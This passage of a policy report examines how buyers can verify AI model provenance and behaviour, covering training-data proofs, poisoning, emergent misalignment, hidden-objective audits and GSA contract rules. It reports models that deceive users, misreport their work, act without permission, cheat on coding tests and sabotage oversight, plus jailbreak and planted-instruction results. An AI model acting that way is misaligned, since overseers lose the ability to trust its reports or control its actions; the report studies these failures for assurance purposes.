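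*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses these attacks, adds two defenses, and sets a harder goal called proof-of-training-data. The record must show which data produced the model, even if a cheater can use more computing power than the original training took.

The first ties the run to its dataset. The developer hashes every item in the data, then hashes the combined list with a random number:

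seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), random number)

The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character in the dataset changes both, so a dishonest developer can't adjust the data to steer the weights.

The second defense relies on memorization. A model fits data it has just trained on slightly better than similar data it hasn't, and the advantage fades as training continues. An auditor can look for this pattern at every checkpoint using only 1% of the data. Made-up checkpoints lack the pattern, and in a run joined from two others, the pattern breaks off at the join.

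Together, these two checks use about 1.3% as much computing as the training itself. Choi and colleagues tested them on their own GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, and looked for the memory pattern in public models with up to 1 billion weights. In one experiment, they secretly added code amounting to 5% of the data in a single segment. The memory check missed it, because an auditor can't test for data it doesn't know about. But the weights had moved suspiciously far in that segment, and re-running the segment exposed the difference.

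Choi and colleagues admit that small additions can escape detection, so the method can't rule out a planted backdoor. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the developer doesn't know all the training data in advance. The auditor must see the data, weights and code, and needs hardware that can repeat a segment of training.

*Verde* (2025) proposes having several organizations run the same training, with a referee to settle any disagreement. This works if at least one of them is honest, but they all have to do the full computation. A leading developer is unlikely to give several outsiders its data and pay each of them to repeat a huge training run.

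### An audit of 100 segments

Suppose a developer's record has 10,000 training segments and the developer falsified 1% of them. If an auditor re-runs 100 segments chosen at random, and a re-run always exposes a false one, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

This costs about 1% of the original training. Raising the chance to 95% takes roughly 300 segments.

| Share of segments falsified | 10 re-run | 100 re-run | 300 re-run |
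|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.01% (one segment) | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

A 63% chance of exposure would probably deter a company that faces triple damages for a false statement. The audit is much less useful against someone who needs to hide only one change. If the developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, each segment contains 1.5 billion. Inserting 250 poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens each would enlarge one segment by less than 0.02%. The auditor has a 1% chance of picking that segment, and the change could easily fall within the tolerance.

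An audit can also flag honest developers by mistake. If 1% of honestly reported segments exceed the tolerance by chance, an auditor who re-runs 100 has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. The auditor should therefore repeat any failed segment on hardware like the original before accusing anyone.

The developer must also publish a hash of the complete record before the auditor chooses which segments to check. Otherwise, it could fake only the segments that the auditor leaves out. Storage is another constraint. At two terabytes each, 10,000 checkpoints of a trillion-weight model take up 20 petabytes. Keeping only 1,000 would cut this to two petabytes, but each segment would be ten times as long, and re-running 100 of them would take 10% of the original training compute. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead re-run a chosen segment and save checkpoints closer together,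 so that the auditor has to check only a small piece.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. To prove a training run, the developer first publishes commitments to its data and weights, which fix them without disclosing them, much as a hash does. The developer then turns every calculation in the training into equations and produces a short proof that they all hold. The buyer has to accept some standard cryptographic assumptions, but doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer or see the data. In principle, this is the best evidence that a particular dataset produced a particular model.

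Cryptographic proofs of training are slow to generate. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared earlier systems, and the largest network in that comparison was an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. Proving one training step took 882 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.13 seconds. The GPT-2 model that Choi and colleagues trained needed 18,000 steps. At 882 seconds each, the proofs would take about six months, and this estimate is too low because GPT-2 is 12 times larger than the classifier. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a zero-knowledge method for fine-tuning language models, but they consider the computation such proofs require an obstacle to practical use.

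Liang and colleagues' system lets a developer prove how well its finished model performs. The developer first commits to the model's weights, and the auditor then chooses some passages of text. The developer proves how well those weights predict the passages, or how they score on another measure that the auditor set beforehand. This order prevents the developer from tuning the model to the test. Although the "PoT" in the system's name stands for "proof of training", the proof does not show how the developer trained the model.

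Because the proof doesn't cover training, it can handle far larger models. Liang and colleagues report 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and a 512-token passage, plus a one-time commitment that takes roughly two minutes per billion weights. They added up the times for separate operations on made-up numbers and did not run a complete proof about a working model. They also warn against treating such a certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or provenance.

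### What the methods can settle

| Method | Largest model shown | Claim it can support | Question about behavior that it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model signing | Any size | File: the developer signed these exact weights | Do the weights contain a backdoor? |
| Signed build record | No limit in principle | Process: this run produced these weights, if the platform is honest | Did the run teach the model anything unwanted? |
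| Hardware attestation of training | 124 million weights from scratch; 8 billion fine-tuned | Process: this program and data produced these weights | What will the model do after learning from this data? |
| Hardware attestation of tests | 8 billion | Process: these weights got this score | How will the model answer other questions? |
| Proof-of-training-data | 1 billion | Process: the declared data accounts for most of the training | Did a few hundred undeclared documents plant a backdoor? |
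| Zero-knowledge proof of training | 10.1 million | Process: the developer followed these exact steps | What will the model do after those steps? |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | 13 billion, from separate timings | Process: these weights got this score | How will the model handle other text? |

A developer can combine several of these methods. Chantasantitam and colleagues describe a chain of hardware attestations, one covering the fine-tuning and the next covering an answer from the resulting model. A customer could then confirm that the answer came from weights fine-tuned on the declared data. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model can't extend the chain back to the original training unless that developer kept attestation records too.

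No chain of this kind can establish a claim about a model's behavior. Each method confirms something about an existing file or a calculation already run, while a claim about behavior also covers calculations that nobody has run yet. Duddu and colleagues similarly note that hardware attestation can confirm that a developer used a training method meant to protect personal data, but not that the developer implemented it correctly. Likewise, even a perfect proof that a developer ran a backdoor scanner would not make the scanner miss fewer backdoors.

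Hardware attestation comes closest to providing evidence of how a system behaves when it covers a safeguard in use. It could show that a particular filter checked every answer before the customer saw it, which buyers can't confirm today. It would not show whether the filter catches a harmful answer in a form that nobody has tested.

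## Whether secure development shows that a model behaves well

An official who is choosing a model mostly wants to know how it will behave, and no chain of signatures or proofs can answer that. It is tempting to get an answer from the attested practices instead:

1. The developer followed the practices it signed for.
2. Those practices close the routes by which anyone else could alter the model.
3. A model that nobody else has altered behaves as its developer intended.
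4. The model is therefore fit for use.

This argument works fairly well for a login routine, because the programmers wrote down what they intended and a reviewer can read it. It is weaker for a trained model, mostly at the third step.

### Following the practices and closing the routes

The first premise is the one that an attestation directly supports, and an inspector can check most of the practices.

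The second premise is only partly true. Access controls and signed files make it much harder to tamper with the weights, but they don't stop poisoned text that the developer itself collects from the web, or flaws that it inherits from another company's model.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the developer intended what the buyer needs. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to state exactly what it covers. A chatbot that behaves as its developer intended in casual conversation may still be a poor tool for deciding who gets disability benefits.

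### Misbehavior without an intruder

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a narrow change in training can affect a model's behavior on other subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and tested for it in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each subject, and a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They fine-tuned each copy of the model on one kind of answer, then asked it 44 questions that might draw out bad behavior. They counted an answer as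 misaligned only if it showed malicious intent toward people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. When the researchers asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and a person checking the data is less likely to notice the subtle ones.

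The team also varied the training:

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong advice, given to a GPT-4o without safety training | Broad misalignment, about as much as with safety training |
| Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers | Broad misalignment |
| A mixture of right and wrong answers | Depends on the share of wrong ones |
| Real coding tasks on which the model learned to cheat | No broad misalignment, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |
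| Data written by people | Broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original was slightly misaligned |
| 200 harmless examples after the insecure code | Misalignment gone |

A developer could have run any of these experiments in a locked-down cluster, with a complete manifest and a signed weights file. The model would still have recommended bank robbery, even though every security practice had worked.

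A careful developer would not train a model on thousands of false answers, and the results for human-written data suggest that ordinary errors are less dangerous. The coding result is closer to normal practice, because a developer that rewards code for passing tests can end up rewarding a model that cheats on them. Correcting the behavior also takes little effort, but the developer has to notice the problem first. The experiments therefore show that the third premise does not always hold, but not how often it fails in commercial models.

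Emergent misalignment may be hard to notice. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it varied from question to question, so a short test could miss it. They could partly predict scores on individual questions from the model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning, which might eventually help a developer decide where to look. They found no strong case in which changing the learning schedule let the model learn the narrow task equally well and stay better behaved in general.

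### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In a commercial example, OpenAI announced on September 28, 2026 that it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done badly in the company's own alignment tests. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, and to use it in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

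thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which Jain described two ways the new model was worse than GPT-6 Astra. It was more deceptive and wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to reuse the same base model with more reinforcement learning, which suggests it blames the later training more than the pre-training.

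OpenAI said it did not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of the test results, and it did not claim that anyone had tampered with the model. An attestation to its security practices would probably have read the same for that model as for GPT-6 Astra, which it did release, and one signature on the common form could have covered both. Such an attestation is little help to an official who has to decide whether to use one of them.

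The case does show that some processes help, since OpenAI's tests caught the problem. But testing protects the buyer only if the developer holds back a model that fails. A developer could attest to a release rule, such as not shipping a version that scores worse than its predecessor on named tests of honesty and staying within scope.

OpenAI doesn't accept the third premise either, at least while developing a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, says the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on security and sandboxing.

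### Why aviation relies on process

Defenders of process evidence can point to aviation. Regulators certify flight software largely by how its developers wrote, reviewed and documented it, because testing can't demonstrate failure rates as low as airliners need.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long such testing would take. Suppose a system may fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is then about 10¹⁰ hours. If testers run n copies at once and replace any that fail, the expected time until they have seen r failures is

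D = 10¹⁰ × r/n hours

With one copy, the first failure takes about 1.14 million years to appear. With 10,000 copies it still takes 114 years, and a single failure is too little data for a good estimate.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, came to the same conclusion from the opposite direction. They asked what an observer with no other information should believe after watching a program run for t₀ hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another t hours is

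t₀/(t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure. An observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure before it had a 50% chance of running a billion more.

The avionics standard therefore set no numerical limit on software errors, because the available methods "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed". The same problem arises outside aviation. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

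A model developer could likewise argue that a clean test of 10,000 requests can't rule out rare failures, so the buyer should give some weight to how carefully the developer worked. This argument has some merit, because careful engineering can produce very reliable systems that nobody could have proved reliable in advance. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of Bell's telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in 1990.

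However, Littlewood and Strigini were not impressed by process evidence. If a method has succeeded on all n earlier projects and the observer knows nothing else, the chance that it succeeds on the next one is

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

After ten successes in a row, this probability is 92%. They thought even that was probably too optimistic, because the next product may differ from the earlier ones in some important way, and they concluded that a good development method alone supports "only modest claims". GPT-6.1 Astra is a good example. Judging by its version number, it appears to be a small update to a model OpenAI had released less than a month earlier, yet it was worse than that model in two important ways.

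The comparison with aviation also leaves out how often models fail. Regulators turned to process because flight software fails too rarely to measure, but many language model failures are common enough to appear in ordinary tests. If a model oversteps its instructions once in 100 tasks, 300 suitable tests have a 95% chance of showing this at least once. For failures like that, a buyer has no reason to accept process evidence in place of a test result.

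### Tracing a requirement to code

Aviation regulators also require more than good habits. Developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must also trace the code back to the requirements, so that code which serves no requirement stands out. Butler and Finelli could write that software is "either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification" because a specification exists and an engineer can compare the code with it.

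One requirement is that an assistant must ask before contacting an outside service. In flight software, an engineer could point to the lines that enforce such a rule, but nobody could point to the weights in GPT-6.1 Astra that were supposed to make the model ask, or to the ones that made it proceed without asking. Tracing from the weights back to the requirements also fails. The model trained on bad car advice had acquired a function that no requirement mentioned, and a reviewer reading the weights could not have found it. A model developer that borrows aviation's argument for process is therefore leaving out much of what makes the process convincing.

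Developers can recover part of the trace by moving requirements out of the model. If ordinary code blocks every outside connection until the user clicks "approve", a reviewer can read that code, and whether the model reliably requests approval matters much less. Littlewood and Strigini similarly advised designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear power guidelines under which an assessor could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked. An agency could be similarly strict about models.

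This works for actions that code can recognize, such as opening a connection or spending money. Code can't distinguish a summary that subtly favors one bidder from any other text, so the buyer still depends on the model to summarize fairly.

### Audits for hidden objectives

An auditor can also look for bad behavior directly. Marks and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a game. One group trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the reward model that graded its answers, and not to reveal this objective. Four other teams, who didn't know the objective, then tried to find it.

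Three of the four teams succeeded, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without the data failed. An agency that uses a model over the internet doesn't have the training data either. In an attestation, a developer's promise to give an outside auditor access to that data may therefore be worth more than a promise of an audit alone.

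A single model with one hidden objective is a small sample. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models by combining 14 hidden behaviors with four training methods, then trained the models not to confess. One behavior was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally.

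The auditor was an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and succeeded if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best added tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. The models that were hardest to audit had learned their behavior from example conversations and had been penalized for admitting it. For those models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

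These rates put a rough limit on how reassuring a clean audit can be. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden behavior, and that the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 58% of such behaviors, a clean result lowers the chance to

(0.1 × 0.42)/(0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%

At a detection rate of 22.2%, it falls only to about 8%.

A real audit by a stronger model or a skilled human team might find more than Haiku did. But real audits could also find less, because the agent was told that there was something to find and had ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviors planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to detect than ones that develop more diffusely, as GPT-6.1 Astra's problems presumably did.

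### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into separate features, to compare GPT-4o before and after it learned to give bad advice. They narrowed 2.1 million features down to ten that strongly affected misalignment. One of them, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down made the misaligned copies behave better.

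The feature sometimes signaled misalignment before the test questions revealed any, and the researchers suggest using such methods as an early-warning system. A developer could reasonably do this during training. But the researchers found the feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned, so the absence of a signal is evidence only against that kind of misalignment.

Results were weaker when the auditor didn't know what it was looking for. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, although they helped with one behavior, a bias against AI regulation. On the easiest group of models, the auditor found this bias in 8 of 16 runs with the tool and 1 of 16 without. Tools that read or change a model's internal activity made the auditor slightly worse on average at auditing the models penalized for confessing, partly because noisy results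 led it to pursue false leads. So for now, interpretability can add to other evidence, but an attestation shouldn't rely on it.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models use safety cases to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

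Unlike an attestation, an assurance case requires the developer to connect its practices to the outcome. Suppose an agency wants an assistant that summarizes contract bids. The case might start from the claim that the assistant will not send bid documents outside the agency. To support it, the developer could offer the code that blocks outside connections, the results of attempts to get around that code, and an attestation that it delivered the same version it tested. A reviewer can challenge any of this evidence, or the reasoning that connects it to the claim. The attestation is useful here because without it, the test results might be from a different model.

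On the same day that it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

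Some of the guidelines would make good process claims. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers should review each case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. A run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time. Developers should also be able to find everything they made with a misaligned model's output, such as training data or scores, so that they can undo its effects. In November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases.

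An agency shouldn't draw strong conclusions from this yet. OpenAI's proposal concerns whether to continue training, not whether a product suits a buyer. The reviewers it describes are the company's own managers, some of whom are responsible for the research. In a further proposal reported in December, OpenAI wanted companies to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold, but it didn't settle how to enforce this. The company also finds that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, so a case that relies on monitoring may not hold for the next model.

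A developer's statement that it wrote a safety case is another process claim, and it can be true even if the case is poor. The agency needs to read the case or pay someone independent to look for its weak points. Even a good case has limits. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a strong record with a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

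### What is left of the argument

A weaker conclusion survives. The attested practices make some causes of bad behavior less likely and say little about the others.

| Cause of bad behavior | What sound security practices tell the buyer |
|---|---|
| An outsider edits the weights | This is much less likely |
| A dishonest employee edits the weights | This is less likely, especially if changes need two people's approval |
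| Someone plants text on a page that the developer collects | This is slightly less likely |
| Training rewards the model for cheating or overstepping | Almost nothing |
| Users make a kind of request that nobody tested | Almost nothing |

As a made-up example, suppose a buyer estimates a 2% chance that somebody has tampered with a model and a 20% chance that ordinary training has left it with a serious fault. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 21.6%. If good security cuts the chance of tampering to 0.5%, the total falls only to 20.4%.

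Those figures weight all faults equally, which understates the value of security. A fault left by training can appear anywhere, often in a test, whereas a saboteur chooses the fault, the moment and the victim, and tries to keep it out of the tests. An agency that expects a foreign intelligence service to target its chatbot could reasonably spend a lot to remove that 1.5%, as long as it doesn't assume this also addresses the other 20%.

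## Who answers for an open-weight or third-party base model

A company that sells a chatbot to a federal agency may have built it on another organization's base model, so a saboteur could reach the agency by tampering with that model instead of attacking the company. Each organization in the supply chain knows things the others don't, and the agency usually has a contract with only one of them.

### Borrowed software and borrowed models

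Under CISA's common form, a producer does not have to attest to third-party components it builds into its product, beyond making qualified promises about their security and provenance. An agency also needs no attestation for software it writes itself or free software it obtains directly.

This rule makes sense for ordinary software. A payroll program might use a small third-party library to work out which day of the week a date falls on. If somebody finds a flaw in the library, the payroll company can replace it without changing the rest of the program. The company signs for the code it wrote, which calculates what people are paid.

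A product built by fine-tuning a third-party base model gets nearly all of its abilities, and most of its possible faults, from that model. Suppose a company takes a base model trained on 15 trillion tokens and fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens of procurement documents. The original developer used 1.5 million times as much text. Replacing the base model would effectively mean building and testing a new product.

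It doesn't follow that the original developer should answer for the product. The bad-advice experiments on GPT-4o showed that a small amount of later training can undo much of a developer's careful work, and the developer of an open-weight model can't know what thousands of strangers will do to their copies. Neither the original developer nor the company building on its model can vouch for the whole product.

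### What NIST asks of a company that adopts a model

In task PW.4.4 of the NIST profile, Booth and colleagues recommend that a company verify an acquired model's integrity, provenance and security before using it, and scan and test it for vulnerabilities and malicious content. They recommend the same for acquired datasets, reward models and settings.

A company could follow PW.4.4 conscientiously and still know little about how somebody else trained the model. It can check the model's integrity by itself if the developer has signed it. Provenance is harder to check, because the company can only read the records the developer chose to publish. A scan for backdoors has the same limits whoever runs it.

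Booth and colleagues also want companies to tell suppliers of commercial components their security requirements (PO.1.3). This works when the developer is selling something. A developer that posts weights for anyone to download has made no agreement with the company and may never learn that the company is using them.

The profile generally treats responsibility as shared. In its example, one organization produces a model, a second hosts a system that runs it, and others use that system. The profile has these parties divide the tasks by agreement, which works if they are willing to negotiate but doesn't settle who answers for the work of a party that won't.

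### Three versions of a GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for much of the federal government, has come closer to a binding answer. In 2026 it wrote a contract clause for large language models (LLMs), GSAR 552.239-7001. The clause relies heavily on flow-down, which requires the main contractor to pass certain terms on to its suppliers.

| | March draft | June draft | September 28 version |
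|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The contract is for AI capabilities | An LLM will process government data | The LLM is a material feature of the purchase, and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
| Who is covered besides the contractor | Anyone who provides, operates or licenses the AI system | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers, with a companion clause for each role | Subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model, to the extent that they handle government data |
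| Foreign models | Banned, along with foreign components | Ban removed | Contractors must make the most use they can of US systems protected from foreign control |

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) made a contractor that used another company's AI system "responsible for the Service Provider's adherence to this clause". Within 30 days of winning the contract, the contractor had to disclose every AI system it used. The government could also run its own tests on the finished system at any time, without revealing the questions.

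Contractors objected to the ban on foreign components, among other things. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (Kramarczyk and Robbins) reports that the ban extended even to open-source data and research. GSA dropped the ban in June, but its new flow-down terms applied all the way up the supply chain. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) notes that the terms covered companies that might not be party to the main contract.

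This was a particular problem for open-weight models. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called the flow-down obligations unworkable for the developers of such models. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia all objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. PSC's complaint seems fair, because a contractor that has only downloaded a developer's model can't make the developer accept contract terms.

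GSA narrowed the clause again in September. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* describes the new two-part test for when the clause applies. The test excludes a contractor's back-office use of an LLM and products in which the LLM is incidental. GSA also dropped the four companion clauses, and the text still refers to the four roles but no longer defines them. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations, so it could take effect on October 19, before any formal rulemaking.

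### What the contractor must do now

According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the contractor's main duties are to use "best efforts" to investigate subcontractors before choosing them and oversee them afterwards, and to report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. The contractor shows compliance through flow-down clauses, records of its investigations, and attestations from its subcontractors.

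Those attestations are narrow in scope. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the investigation is meant to establish that a subcontractor can handle government data, and an attestation or existing audit material can serve as evidence. A subcontractor could truthfully attest that it stores prompts securely and deletes them on time without telling the agency anything about poisoned training data.

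GSA may have had a legal reason not to prescribe its own signed form. Its regulations must not require a certification from a contractor unless a particular statute allows it (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*).

The definition of a subcontractor matters even more. According to Wiley, a subcontractor is a firm that supplies goods or services in connection with the contract and also processes, transmits or handles government data. A developer that answers requests over the internet fits this definition because every prompt passes through its servers, but one that has only published its weights and never sees a prompt does not. Excluding the second developer seems to answer PSC's complaint and is reasonable in a clause about safeguarding data, but it means the organization that did most to determine the product's behavior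 may have no obligations.

GSA also treats open models differently according to how much their developers publish. Contractors don't have to pass on the terms about foreign origin and control for a "Fully Open Model", whose weights, code and datasets are all available for inspection. An "Open-Weight Model", whose weights are public but whose training code and data are not, is defined separately and doesn't appear to get this exemption. Most well-known open-weight models fall into this second category. If a contractor pays a cloud company to run one on government data, the cloud company would apparently have to accept the terms about foreign origin and control.

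The distinction favors openness, but public data may not be clean. An outsider could in principle inspect all 15 trillion tokens of an open dataset, but would still have trouble finding 250 poisoned documents.

### Notices of model changes

A contractor that uses another company's model may not know when the model changes. GSA's March draft required contractors to make a reasonable effort to give agencies access to a replacement model alongside the old one, for 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. Contractors also had to report within seven days any change they identified that materially weakened the model's safeguards or increased its bias, and to give 30 days' notice before adding a new provider.

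Legal 500 lists notice of model changes among the final clause's requirements, and warns that a contractor may depend on its model provider for this information. If the provider changes the model behind its service without telling the contractor, the contractor can't report the change until someone notices different answers. The contractor therefore needs its provider to promise notice of model changes too, with a shorter deadline so that the contractor has time to report them.

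Open-weight models have an advantage here. A downloaded file doesn't change unless somebody changes it, and the contractor can check its hash every morning.

### Accepting responsibility and stating facts

Legal 500 emphasizes that contractors remain responsible even for a model they don't control. Contracts often work this way. A builder may have to replace a cracked window that another company made, whether or not the builder could have seen the flaw. The builder can allow for this risk in its price, buy insurance or pick a better supplier, and the customer has to deal with only one company.

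Attesting to a base model's security is different from accepting liability for it, because the signer states something as a fact. A contractor can agree to pay if the model turns out to have a backdoor, but it can't honestly state that the model has none. If an agency treats the two as the same, it will get signed claims that nobody has checked.

The contractor also has little chance of recovering its losses from the developer of an open-weight model, because common open licenses provide the files "as is", with no warranty.

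An agency can reasonably make one company responsible for the whole product, but it still has to decide who states which facts. There are four obvious arrangements: the original developer signs the attestation, the integrator (the company that builds the product) signs for everything, each company signs for its own stage, or nobody signs and the buyer tests the product.

| Case | Original developer signs | Integrator signs for everything | Each signs for its own stage | Nobody signs and the buyer tests |
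|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reached through an API | Covers the model but not the product | The integrator can't check the weights or the training | Works well | The model may change after the test |
| US fine-tune of a Chinese open-weight model | Unlikely, and hard to enforce | The integrator can't know how the base was trained | Works, with a blank entry for the base | Finds common faults but could miss a backdoor |
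| Merged or compressed derivative | Doesn't cover the new file | Honest only if it knows every ancestor | Works until the chain reaches an anonymous uploader | Necessary, because the file is new |
| Agency's own download | Useful if the developer has published a signed statement | There is no integrator except the agency | The agency records its own stage | The main safeguard |
| Undisclosed base model | The buyer doesn't know whom to ask | Works for a list of the models used | Impossible until the vendor names the base | Can identify some ancestors |

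### A model reached through an API

Suppose a small firm sells an agency an assistant that forwards every question to a large developer's model through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's. The firm never has the weights, so it can't compute their hash or scan them. The developer has all the relevant records but doesn't know which instructions and filters the firm has added.

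The model's developer and the firm that builds an assistant on it should each sign for what they did. The developer can describe how it guarded the weights and which tests it ran on the model, and the firm can describe its filters and its tests of the finished assistant. The developer's statement would have legal force even if it went only to the firm, because the False Claims Act also covers anyone who causes another company to submit a false claim. A firm that relied on the statement in good faith would probably not be liable, unless it had ignored a warning.

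A firm of 20 people has little bargaining power with a model developer that has millions of customers. It would help if the developer published one standard attestation for each model version, which every integrator could attach. The agency could also refuse to buy products built on models that lack one, which would put pressure on the developer that the small firm can't apply.

### A US fine-tune of a Chinese model

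Here the original developer is unlikely to sign an attestation, and a US court would struggle to punish it for a false statement. That leaves the US firm and the buyer to answer for the model.

The best public evidence of what a buyer can find is a September 2025 comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with several US models. It was published by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests AI models. When testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

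CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's signature to run these tests. The results are more informative about the model's behavior than most statements a developer could sign, and they would help an agency rule out a model with weak safeguards. But DeepSeek has released newer models since then, and the figures don't apply to a version that a US firm has fine-tuned. Fine-tuning might have made the model refuse more or less often, so someone would have to run the tests again.

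The tests also measure faults that appear often, so they are weak evidence about a backdoor, which can survive fine-tuning and which an ordinary test is unlikely to trigger. The best argument for considering a model's origin is that an agency can't test for every fault, so it has to consider who had the opportunity and motive to plant one. Origin is a crude guide, because an American model trained on poisoned web data could contain a backdoor and a Chinese model may well have none.

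GSA has replaced the March ban with a disclosure requirement. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, contractors must investigate and disclose whether anyone has modified or configured a covered LLM at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements. For a Chinese chatbot model the answer is probably yes, because China regulates what public chatbots may generate. But a US developer that adjusts its model to comply with European law might also have to answer yes. The software industry group BSA had asked GSA to remove the regulatory part of this disclosure, or at least to limit it to systems that were altered at a foreign government's request and differ materially from the standard product. A bare "yes" is nearly useless, so the contractor should have to name the requirement and describe the change.

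The US firm can sign a good statement about its own work. It could give the hash of the file it downloaded, the place and date of the download, its fine-tuning data and the tests it ran afterwards. It should write "unknown" under pre-training data. An agency that won't accept that entry for sensitive work can choose another product, which is better than having the firm vouch for data it doesn't know.

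### Merged and compressed models

To merge two models of the same design, someone averages their weights. If the parents have weights θ_A and θ_B, a simple merge is

θ = λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B

where λ sets how much each parent contributes. Compression stores each weight with fewer digits. Going from 16 bits per weight to four cuts the file to about a quarter of its size and leaves only 16 possible values for each stored number.

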